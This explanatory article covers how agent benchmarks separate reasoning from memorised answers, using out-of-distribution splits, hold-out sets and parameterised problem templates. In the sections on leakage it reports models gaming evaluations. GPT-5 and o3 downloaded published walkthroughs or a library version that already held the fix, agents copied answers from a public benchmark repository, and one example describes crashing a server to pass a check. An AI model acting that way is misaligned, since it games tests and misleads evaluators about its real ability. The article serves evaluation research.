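# Telling reasoning from memorised answers in agent benchmarks: out-of-distribution splits and parameterised problem templates

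## How memorised answers can raise a benchmark score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI agents. An agent is a language model that completes tasks in steps, using tools or acting in some environment. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that one agent is better than another at repairing software, searching the web or solving equations. They assume that the agent worked out the solutions. If it had access to the answers, or to close copies of the tasks, its score partly reflects that access and poorly predicts how the agent will do on new problems.

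Benchmark designers have two main ways to tell reasoning from memorised answers. They can hold back test problems chosen to differ from everything available during development, and they can write problems as templates whose numbers, names or settings change from one test to the next.

### The parts of a benchmark

For an agent that books flights, a benchmark task is an instruction, such as "book the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Denver on 3 May", together with a criterion for success. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here a booking website and its database. The harness is the code around the model that gives it observations, tools and memory and carries out its actions, such as clicking the button when the model outputs "click Search". Once the agent stops, an automatic check determines whether it succeeded. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*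 uses a similar example. The agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether the database holds a reservation. The score is the share of tasks that pass, usually averaged over several attempts because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A memorised answer could therefore be stored in the model's weights or in the harness's code.

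### Templates, instances and hold-out sets

Benchmark authors usually generate at least some of their tasks from templates. A template is a small program that turns a choice of values into a complete problem with its correct answer or check, and each problem it produces is called an instance. For example, MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page tasks for testing web agents, includes a task called *book-flight* whose instructions all follow one pattern. One reads "Book the cheapest one-way flight from: HIB to: SWD on 10/25/2016", and another asks for the shortest flight between two other airports on another day. Only the criterion, date, departure and destination vary.

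The seed is a number that fixes a generator's random choices, so anyone with the template and the seed can recreate the same instance. In MiniWoB++'s *Basic Usage*, the tester resets an environment with the seed 42. Even with a seed, 25 of the 128 MiniWoB++ environments are not fully repeatable, for reasons such as page animations and differences between browser fonts.

A benchmark built from templates can still reuse the same problems. *WebArena* (2023), which tests agents on working copies of websites, has 812 tasks made from 241 templates, and those tasks stay the same from one test to the next. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) reproduces one of the templates, a request for the minimum travel time by car between two places. Someone has to fill in new places before that template can produce a problem that a memorised answer would not solve.

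A hold-out set consists of problems that benchmark authors keep from developers until the final test. MiniWoB++'s *flight.AA*, a search task on a version of the American Airlines website, has a small hold-out set. Its instructions come from a fixed set, and a switch selects the training or test scenarios. An out-of-distribution (OOD) split is a hold-out set that differs from the development problems in a stated way, such as new parameter ranges, templates or environments. If all the development problems are one-way trips between American cities in 2016, more trips of that kind would make an ordinary hold-out set, while round trips or a different airline's site would make an OOD split. How much the split should differ from the development problems depends on how general an ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

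Some developers test on both held-out tasks and separate benchmarks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each development benchmark has 60 training tasks and 29 to 100 held-out tasks, and the final test adds five benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) offers voluntary testing on unseen data in a sequestered environment, to reduce the risk that test data enter training.

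### What can lie behind a correct answer

Suppose the agent books the right flight from Boston to Denver. It may have recalled the answer because its training data contained this exact instruction and the flight number. It may have recalled the solution to a near copy, such as the same trip on 2 May, and repeated the steps with a different date. It may have a method that works only on a familiar range of tasks. For example, if the site always lists the cheapest flight first, taking the top row works when a task asks for the cheapest flight but fails when it asks for the shortest one. Or it may have a method for the whole family of problems, which is to read the criterion, compare the flights and choose the one that meets it.

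Below, "reasoning" means having a method of that general kind, regardless of how the model works internally. The distinctions are matters of degree, because a model can recall half a solution and work out the rest, and every method fails on some problems.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examines STeP, an agent whose method has a narrow range. STeP led the WebArena leaderboard at the time with 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written procedures for particular WebArena tasks into the agent. For instance, to reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent adds a fixed suffix and the user's name to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. The paper acknowledges that this design makes sense for STeP's developers, who wanted composable procedures for tasks known in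 advance. But the score can mislead a company that uses the leaderboard to predict how an agent will perform on websites in general.

The 35.8% score does not show this. An average depends heavily on which tasks go into it. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that finds its way to a reward in half of 100 trials. If 1,000 trials are added in which the reward lies straight ahead, and the agent passes them all, its success rate rises to 95%, although it navigates no better than before. WebArena also has easy tasks. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* reports that an agent can pass some of them by immediately answering "N/A" without taking any action.

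NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. An agent that has memorised the fixed questions can score very well on the first and badly on the second. Careful statistical analysis cannot correct for this, because estimating generalised accuracy from the fixed questions requires them to be representative of the wider population, and they no longer are once an agent has memorised them.

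### How answers leak

Contamination means that test problems, their answers or close copies were available to the model in training or to the agent during the test. Developers train models on text from public websites, where benchmarks and discussions of them are posted, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. SWE-bench and other benchmarks built from real software projects are also exposed because the projects' public code contains the fixes.

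A developer can also build answers into the harness. This is a form of overfitting, which means adapting a model or harness to particular test problems in ways that do not carry over to others. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting a much more serious problem for agents than contaminated training data, because agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred samples and a developer can program knowledge of them directly into the agent, whereas a model may not absorb a text it was trained on.

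This can happen automatically and without the developer intending it. In "harness evolution", a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the harness using benchmark results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, objected that earlier studies had tuned harnesses on the same tasks they used to report scores. They ran their own comparison with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Even with the tests available as feedback, the evolved harnesses averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, against 67.6% for the starting harness. Making five attempts with the starting harness and keeping any that passed the tests gave 82.0%. When they tuned on some tasks and tested on others, harness evolution again showed no consistent advantage. Much of the apparent improvement in harness design probably came from repeated attempts and adaptation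 to the particular tasks.

Holding out tasks catches this kind of overfitting, but it misses habits that fit the whole benchmark. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, give the example of OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the statements of units have a table starting on the next line of text, so a harness can improve its score by looking for the unit just above the table. This rule also works on the held-out questions, because they use the same documents. To expose such rules, Zhu and colleagues change how a benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks themselves. When they removed the known shortcuts from a synthetic benchmark, a harness from an existing method, HarnessEvolve, had 18.27% accuracy, while one from their own method, which guards against shortcuts, had 38.30%. Their evidence from real software tasks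 is weaker. Changing the layout cut the HarnessEvolve harness's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points, but the test had only 21 tasks, so the drop is equivalent to one task.

The last route is available only to agents, which can look up the answer during the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this solution contamination. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* defines it as solving a task with information that the evaluators did not intend the agent to have and that the realistic setting would not offer. It can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so keeping the answers out of the training data does not prevent it.

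CAISI found its examples by searching old evaluation logs with a language model and having people check the hits. Cybench sets security puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, sometimes downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the string they found in it. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix an old bug in an open-source library, o3 fetched a newer version of the library that already contained the fix. Agents can still find answers without internet access. A project's version history may include the later fix, and NIST found one Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could open.

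How much this inflates scores varies widely. In CAISI's overview, Hamin and Edelman report successful solution contamination in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. But NIST's *Background* also reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15% on the benchmarks it examined. Question-answering agents that browse the web are especially likely to find benchmark answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers.

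Such leakage can be partial. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, results that give away some of the question's context and so narrow the search, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) adds cases in which the test supplies the hint, for example when error messages or repeated scores let an agent narrow down the answer. Some benchmark operators now penalise looking up answers. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt scores zero if the agent finds the solution on the internet, and every passing attempt must come with a record of the agent's steps.

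Looking up an answer has the same effect on the score as memorising it, though it is not memorisation in the ordinary sense. CAISI distinguishes both from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the check without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to exploit a particular flaw might instead flood a server until it crashes. Changing the numbers in a problem does little to prevent grader gaming.

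### The lookup table

Kapoor and colleagues observe that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. For example, a program that stored the text of 100 booking tasks and the correct flight for each would pass all 100 without comparing any prices.

If only the day of the month changes in each task, the program scores zero if it needs an exact match, because it finds no entry. If it uses the closest entry instead, it books the flight for the old date and also fails, unless the check looks only at the flight number and the cheapest flight has the same number on both days. So the change must alter the correct answer in a way the check detects. A longer table would help little, because two criteria, 100 airports and 90 dates already allow 1,782,000 different instructions, and the published ones cover almost none of them.

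A new date defeats the table, but it does not defeat everything short of reasoning:

| What the agent has | Same task again | New date | "Shortest" in place of "cheapest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored answer | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The steps for a near copy | Passes | Passes if the old steps still fit | Usually fails |
| The rule "take the top row" | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the top flight is also the shortest |
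| A method for comparing flights by any criterion | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Drawing new values from the original range exposes memorised answers, but detecting the top-row rule requires an out-of-distribution split that changes the feature the rule depends on.

### When the fresh problems are at fault

If an agent does clearly worse on new problems than on original benchmark problems of the same kind, memorisation is a likely reason. The rival explanation is that the new problems are harder or faulty.

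Suppose an agent passes 85 of 100 original booking tasks and 60 of 100 fresh ones with new dates. It may have worked out 60 of the originals and recalled the other 25. But an agent that worked out all 85 would get the same scores if 25 of the fresh tasks it could otherwise have passed were faulty, either because there were no flights on the new date or because the check tested for the wrong date.

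Faults on this scale occur even in tasks that people have written and reviewed. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points for reasons unrelated to memorisation, while their ranking hardly changed. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task that is known to pass the check. It considers a task more likely broken than hard if a strong model never solves it in many attempts.

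A reference solution shows that a problem is solvable, but the problem may still be harder than the one it replaces. Burnell and colleagues distinguish features that ought to affect a task's difficulty, such as fog for a self-driving car, from features that ought not to, such as the colour of an obstacle. Replacing Denver with Dallas should be a change of the second kind, but it makes the task harder if Dallas has forty flights a day and Denver has four. An agent that actually compares the flights but occasionally makes a mistake will then score lower on the new task, even if it hadn't memorised the answer to the old one.

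## What to hold out: new instances, new ranges, new tasks or new domains

An agent that passes new booking tasks on a familiar airline's site probably did not rely on stored answers. This result gives little reason to think it could use another airline's site or cancel a flight it had booked. Testing each of these claims requires a different kind of hold-out set.

### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality and propose what a benchmark at each level should hold out.

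A distribution-specific benchmark covers one fixed kind of problem, such as American grade-school arithmetic, so its hold-out set only needs new problems of the same kind. A task-specific benchmark covers one task, such as booking a flight, but the agent has to cope with changed conditions, such as a new site layout, so the hold-out set should be out of distribution. A domain-general benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to do any task in a domain such as web browsing, so its designers must hold out whole tasks. A general-purpose benchmark spans several domains, such as web browsing and robotics, so they must hold out entire domains. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone needs this last type, since a collection of domain-general benchmarks might serve the same purpose.

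They then checked how many existing agent benchmarks meet these requirements. The first version of their paper, from July 2024, covers 17 benchmarks, and the journal version, from May 2025, covers 33.

| Level | What to hold out | Appropriate hold-outs, 2024 | Appropriate hold-outs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Out-of-distribution problems | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
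| Domain-general | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no hold-out set and no announced plan for one. In the larger survey it was 17 of 33. The count is generous, because a stated intention to add a suitable hold-out set was enough to qualify. It also depends on judgement, because many benchmark papers do not state how general an ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and Kapoor and colleagues had to guess. For example, ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, holds out some rooms for testing but uses the same six types of task in training and testing. It fails because they class it as domain-general, but it would have passed if they had classed it as task-specific.

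### How STeP reached 35.8% on WebArena

WebArena has no hold-out set, so developers can study its tasks while building an agent and then report the agent's score on those same tasks. STeP's leading score is an example of this.

In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) describe a library of 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one sort of subtask. The model can call one policy from inside another. To write the library, they grouped WebArena's requests by the procedure each one needs. By their count, the 14 policies cover at least 50 of 170 kinds of request. Some of the instructions would help on many websites, such as advice to take notes while paging through old orders. Others apply only to WebArena's sites, such as the rule for Reddit profiles and one for sorting a shop's products by adding a fixed string to the web address. Another tells the agent that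 it cannot change the delivery address on an order and should answer "N/A".

The paper's final version reports 33.5% on 804 tasks, against 14.9% for an earlier GPT-4 agent. The improvement was largest on the copy of Reddit, from 11% to 59%, and Sodhi and colleagues observe that the biggest gains came on sites where the policies cover more of the requests. Knowledge of the benchmark's tasks probably explains much of the improvement. The agent's design mattered too, since the score was only 23% when they put the policies' instructions and examples into one prompt of up to 8,000 tokens. Faulty scoring also raised the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that a limit on posting had interfered with 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks, and that STeP's logs counted some failed tasks as solved.

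An ordinary hold-out set would not have revealed the tuning. *WebArena* has 3.3 tasks per template on average, so if its designers had withheld a random fifth of the tasks, most of those would have shared a template with a development task, and the same policy would have covered both. None of the site-specific policies would have worked on entirely new websites. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would have scored drastically lower on such sites, but they did not test this.

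This was legitimate, because Sodhi and colleagues wanted to test whether a model does better with small procedures it can combine than with one long prompt, and someone has to write those procedures. The first limitation they list is that users must identify the common subtasks and write new policies for every new domain. Kapoor and colleagues place the responsibility for preventing shortcuts on benchmark designers, because designing a benchmark that does not allow shortcuts is much easier than inspecting every agent for them.

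Milder tuning of this kind continued with *Surfer 2* (2025), which added short prompts for each category of WebArena task, loosely following OpenAI's practice of writing prompts for each site. Better checks do not address the problem. WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses, has audited tasks and stricter scoring but keeps the original setting.

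### A ladder of splits

There are several steps between a fresh draw of the same problems and a new domain. To distinguish them, let τ be a template, θ the values that fill it, and Θ the range from which those values come, so that τ(θ) is an instance. Developers work with values from a development region, Θ_dev, and the final test uses values from a test region, Θ_test. For web and phone tasks, let ρ be the site or app.

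For the booking task, τ is "Book the [criterion] one-way flight from [origin] to [destination] on [date]", and one choice of θ is (cheapest, Boston, Denver, 3 May). Suppose Θ_dev covers two criteria, 100 American airports and 90 spring dates, and ρ is one airline's site.

| Split | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Θ_test = Θ_dev, with values that development did not use | Chicago to Miami on 9 April |
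| New ranges | Θ_test does not overlap Θ_dev | Osaka to Seoul in December |
| Unseen templates | A new τ on the same ρ | Change the seat on a booking |
| New combinations | Development has τ1 and τ2 separately, and the test needs both | Book a flight and change its seat, after practice on each alone |
| Later tasks | Only tasks written after the model's training data end | Use a discount announced last week |
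| Unseen sites or apps | The same τ and θ on a new ρ | Boston to Denver on another airline's site |
| Unseen domains | New templates in a new kind of environment | Repair a program |

The order is only approximate. A designer can combine a date restriction with any other split, and a new template on a familiar site may be harder than a familiar template on a new site.

Passing on **new seeds** rules out the crudest kind of memorisation, which is surprisingly effective on fixed tasks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful attempts and wrote a script that repeats them without any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, which uses phone apps, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

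Each task always starts from the same state, so a script that replays a sequence of actions that worked once will nearly always succeed again. If the model succeeds with probability p and the script's maker can record k attempts, the chance of capturing at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 87.5%. D'Oro and colleagues then built DigiWorld, in which the data, the visual theme and the starting screen all vary. On DigiWorld, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

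A lower score on new seeds is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a 2019 study that rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old images mostly carried over to the new ones, so repeated use of the old test sets was probably not the main cause of the drop.

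Some splits test even less than fresh seeds would. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) divides WebArena into 724 tasks to fill an agent's memory and 88 to test it, with the same mix of requests in both sets. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can reuse its experience, but it cannot show that the agent handles new kinds of request.

**New ranges.** PPNL, a path-planning benchmark in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, tests on grids of different sizes with different numbers of obstacles. RSI-PDEbench, a benchmark for agents that solve differential equations, shifts the equations' coefficients. If an agent passes, its method works beyond the values its developers used. If it fails, its method may have depended on the old range, or the new problems may be harder, since a larger grid usually means a longer path.

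*WebChoreArena* (2025) supplies 117 new templates for the sites that WebArena uses. An agent that does well on both can handle requests beyond WebArena's, though it may still depend on knowing the sites. A lower score on WebChoreArena than on WebArena is hard to interpret, because the new tasks are deliberately tedious and require more memory and calculation.

**New combinations.** STeP did well on a similar test. It averaged 96% across 45 MiniWoB++ tasks, although Sodhi and colleagues used demonstrations from only six of them. It handled *book-flight* by combining procedures for filling in text and choosing a date, and succeeded 90% of the time, against 10% for an agent with a single prompt. An agent that fails combined tasks has not necessarily just memorised the parts. One that books flights correctly 80% of the time and changes seats correctly 80% of the time will do both correctly only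 64% of the time if the errors are independent. OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers know which problems they trained the model on.

A task written after the model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data, although an older near copy may have been. The task also has to be newer than the last change to the harness. If the model's training ended in the winter, the task was published in the spring and a developer adjusted the harness in the summer, the task is no longer new to the whole system.

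**Unseen sites and apps.** A mild version of this test changes only the site's design, a kind of drift that WebArena lacks. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses three websites in six versions each, most modelled on different eras of web design, and sets the same 231 goals on every version. Agents that read the page as text became brittle when trained on a single version. *WebPageBench* (2026) makes a smaller change, altering one control on the page while keeping the instruction and the conditions for success the same.

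*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the whole app but kept the instruction, the values and the condition for success fixed. It used 11 apps from AndroidWorld, an established benchmark of phone tasks, and added 41 others with the same functions. The 11 agents that worked from instructions alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones.

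Memorised solutions to AndroidWorld's tasks cannot fully explain the drop, because across all 13 agents it was about as large on templates inherited from AndroidWorld (13.3 points) as on new ones by Tran and colleagues (13.8 points). Either the agents knew the original apps better, or the new apps are harder to operate. A person completed every task in every app with the same basic actions, so the tasks are possible, but they may not be equally difficult. Giving agents a plan that would suit any app raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five, so the lack of a plan was probably not the main obstacle.

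**Unseen domains.** Researchers can approximate an unseen-domain split by holding out entire benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selected improved agents on one benchmark and then scored them on four others, including weather forecasting and programming contests. Such tests are still rare on public leaderboards. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 13 agent harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 11 of which have results on only one benchmark.

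Agents that learn from experience need a further precaution, whichever of these is held out, because they can learn from the test itself. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) guards against this by setting the test tasks aside before the agent starts learning, freezing its memory and harness during each test, and never returning the results to it. A second batch of tasks can serve the same purpose for tools that rewrite harnesses automatically. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), one such tool, GEPA, produced strong gains on the first batch of tasks but weak or negative transfer to the second.

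### The splits in Mind2Web and AppWorld

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has three of these splits in one benchmark. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with recordings of how people completed them. The sites are grouped into five broad areas (travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information), which the paper calls "domains", although Kapoor and colleagues count all web browsing as one domain.

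Deng and colleagues first set aside all tasks in the information and service areas, which gave 912 cross-domain test tasks. From the remaining areas, they held out all tasks on some websites, which gave 177 cross-website tasks. They then drew 20% of the remaining tasks at random, which gave 252 cross-task tasks, and kept the other 1,009 for training.

Deng and colleagues' best trained model chose the right element and action on 52.0% of steps in the cross-task set, 38.9% in the cross-website set and 39.6% in the cross-domain set. It received the correct history at each step, and it completed only about 3% to 5% of whole tasks. Step accuracy fell sharply on new websites but no further on new subject areas. They infer that the difficulty comes mostly from differences in site design, because tasks in different areas share many operations.

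The 52.0% may be inflated. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that some tasks in the cross-task set are very similar to tasks in the training set, and it rebuilds the split by measuring how many words each pair of tasks on a site shares and moving the least similar tasks into the test set.

Online-Mind2Web replaces Mind2Web's recorded pages with live ones and has 300 tasks on 136 websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced it, found that most agents completed about 30% of the tasks. By October 2025 the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, from GPT-5. Both figures predate the current generation of models. Some live sites also block agents, and *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) had to drop the tasks on those sites, which left 220.

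AppWorld avoids this by simulating everything. Its agents write code to operate nine everyday apps, such as Gmail and Spotify, on behalf of about 100 fictitious people. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks are split into 105 for training, 60 for validation, 168 in a "normal" test set from the same distribution, and 417 in a "challenge" set. The challenge tasks require apps that *Position* (2026) describes as "seen only during test time".

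The *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard at Princeton lists only older models, with a best score of 30.2% from an agent using GPT-4o. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which draws on the benchmark's own public leaderboard and covers 521 tasks, has a top score of 73% from an agent built on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. GPT-4.1 scores 62%. A small model can outscore a larger one if its developers trained it specifically for AppWorld. The normal set is close to what such a model was trained on, so the challenge set is the better guide to how it would handle a new app.

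### Out of distribution for which model?

Mind2Web's splits are out of distribution only for a model trained on its training set. GPT-3.5, which Deng and colleagues tested with three examples in its prompt, got 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6% of steps right on the three test sets. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that an agent trained on other web data also performed similarly on all three. Neither result shows that the model generalises well to new sites, because the sites meant to be familiar were no more familiar to either model than the others.

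Some researchers therefore label each benchmark by its relation to their own training data. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists WebArena as in-domain, because training used the same environment, and four other benchmarks as out of distribution. The paper counts VisualWebArena among the four because its tasks are different, although VisualWebArena, like WebArena, includes a shopping site and a copy of Reddit.

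Such labels cover only the training that the researchers did themselves. They usually start from a model that another company has already trained on a vast amount of text that outsiders can rarely inspect. An airline's site that is missing from the benchmark's training set may still be familiar to the model from public web pages. Ishmam and Marino similarly note that the modern designs in their test resemble sites that current models have probably met in training. Benchmark designers can guarantee that a test differs from the development problems they released, but to make it unfamiliar to every model they have to invent the environment and keep it private, as the makers of ARC-AGI-3 do with some of its games.

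## How a problem template produces fresh test problems

Testing on new values requires new problems, each with a correct answer. Writing them one at a time is slow, so benchmark designers use templates.

### From a source problem to a stored seed

The designer starts with a source problem whose answer a program can calculate, such as booking the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on 3 May. They mark the parts that may vary, which here are the criterion, the two airports, the date and the flights on offer. They set a range for each and add constraints, such as requiring the two airports to differ and one flight to be strictly better than the others.

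The template starts a random-number generator from the seed, draws the values and calculates the answer. It then writes the instruction and sets up the environment. Before releasing the instance, it confirms that a reference solution passes the check and that doing nothing fails it. Finally, it stores the seed with the template's version number, because the same seed can produce a different problem after someone edits the template.

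Here is a complete template for the booking task:

```
TEMPLATE book_flight, version 1

make_instance(seed):
    rng = random_generator(seed)

    repeat
        criterion = rng.pick("cheapest", "shortest")
        origin, destination = rng.pick_two_different(AIRPORTS)
        date = rng.pick(SPRING_DATES)
        flights = flights 101, 102 and 103, each with
                      price    = rng.integer(80, 400) dollars
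                      duration = rng.integer(90, 400) minutes
        if criterion is "cheapest": compare flights by price
        else:                       compare flights by duration
    until one flight has a strictly lower value than the others

    answer = number of that flight
    instruction = "Book the {criterion} one-way flight from {origin}
                   to {destination} on {date}"
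    start_state = database listing the flights by number,
                  with no reservations
    check(state) = state has exactly one reservation,
                   for flight {answer} on {date}

    assert check(start_state) is false
    assert check(start_state + reservation for {answer}) is true

    return instruction, start_state, check, answer, (version 1, seed)
```

Two different seeds might produce these instances:

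| | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Book the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Denver on 3 May | Book the shortest one-way flight from Chicago to Miami on 9 April |
| Flight 101 | $212, 281 minutes | $164, 188 minutes |
| Flight 102 | $187, 335 minutes | $139, 204 minutes |
| Flight 103 | $240, 268 minutes | $121, 312 minutes |
| Answer | 102 | 101 |

The database lists the flights by number rather than by price, because otherwise the top-row rule would pass every "cheapest" instance.

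### One draw for the whole task

A template for arithmetic problems only has to produce a question and a numerical answer. An agent task also needs a starting state, a success check and sometimes a list of expected tool calls, all generated from the same sampled values. If the instruction is to make a reservation for 9 April but the success check requires one for 3 May, every agent that follows the instruction correctly will fail.

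*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) includes the code of a template for sending a text message. One function randomly picks a phone number and a message, and the instruction contains both. The set-up code empties the phone's message database, and the check later searches it for the same number and text. The code then empties the database again so that nothing carries over to the next task. The emulated phone's clock starts at 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 in every run, so a request about "this week" always refers to the same dates.

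Questions about the phone's contents need an extra constraint. One template produces questions about which events are in the calendar on a given date and adds unrelated events as distractors. The distractors must fall on other dates, or they would change the answer.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also generates the expected tool calls. A template, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and a seed determine the prompt, the correct sequence of calls, the final answer and the rules that the agent's calls must follow. The difficulty level changes one feature of the task's structure, such as the length of a list. In one template, the agent receives a list of numbers, sends the even ones to a tool called tool_b and the odd ones to tool_c, and combines the results with tool_d. At the lowest difficulty with seed 2, the list has no odd numbers, so the correct sequence never uses tool_c and one of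 the rules forbids it. If the list contained an odd number, the rule would have to require tool_c instead.

Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

The compliance score can differ sharply from the share of correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs, but its average compliance was only 0.735, mostly because it made calls in the wrong order.

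Records of tool calls can also reveal when a model answers from memory. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where functions and classes are defined in 16 public Python projects. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, answered correctly 49.7% of the time under the default prompt, but its tool results never contained everything named in the correct answer it gave. Across the models, the share of correct answers fell from 52.0% for the most popular projects to 24.0% for the least popular. This is consistent with models recalling training data, although the projects also differed in size and complexity.

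Long tasks may have dozens of intermediate results to grade. PARAMETR-Bench, a small collection of data-analysis tasks in physics, generates its grading rubric from the same sampled values as the data. The designer writes a criterion with gaps for a galaxy's name and its redshift, a measure of how far its light has shifted towards red, and the generator fills the gaps with the values it used to create the galaxy. If the redshift is 0.02978, the completed criterion accepts anything between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A language model then marks the agent's answer against each criterion.

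In another of its tasks, the agent must estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, from invented observations. The generator draws the constant from a distribution centred away from the measured value, so an agent that repeats the textbook figure will usually fail. But a mistake in the generator affects both the data and the rubric, so comparing the two will not reveal it.

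### What happened when only the parameters changed

AndroidWorld has 116 phone tasks in 20 apps and uses a random seed to generate new parameters for each task. Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent, built on GPT-4 Turbo, with three seeds, and it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. With only 116 tasks, chance alone could produce a spread like this.

Their second, more informative experiment compared repeated runs on one seed with runs on many seeds for five tasks, using 20 trials per task. The agent never added an expense or edited a note successfully on the fixed seed, but it often succeeded at both tasks when the seed varied, and the differences were statistically significant.

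The app's design explains the result for expenses. The agent has to choose a category from a row of buttons, only some of which fit on the screen. It could choose "Housing" or "Social", which were visible, but it consistently failed on "Food" and "Other" because it never discovered that the row scrolls sideways. Similarly, in the note task, adding a line at the top takes fewer steps than replacing the text, which requires a long press, a selection and a deletion before any typing.

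If a benchmark's published instance used "Housing" and the fresh one "Food", this agent's scores would falsely suggest memorisation. Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging over seeds, but their main results come from a single seed. Their finding still matters for current agents because *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a phone agent, uses AndroidWorld as its baseline test.

### Writing templates by hand

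Mathematics competitions are a good source of templates because their problems are difficult and have known solutions. The problems are also widely available online, so they are probably in models' training data. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, and wrote Python scripts that vary 100 of them. They followed the approach of MATH(), which had done the same for school competition problems.

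Gulati and colleagues chose the 100 problems to cover many areas of mathematics, but had to leave out problems that do not vary well. Some depend on one particular constant, or have a solution that does not extend to other values. Others contain no constants or have no single final answer. They hope to go beyond 100 and cover the rest with help from AI.

A template works for a problem from 2011 that defines a "growing spiral" as a path from (0, 0) that runs east, north, west, south and so on, with each segment longer than the last. The question is how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of such a path. The answer is 10,053, and it becomes 23,398 when the script replaces 2011 with 4680.

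Only 37 of the 100 variations change a constant in this way. The other 63 rename the variables and reword the problem but keep the same answer, so the 37 are the better test for memorised answers.

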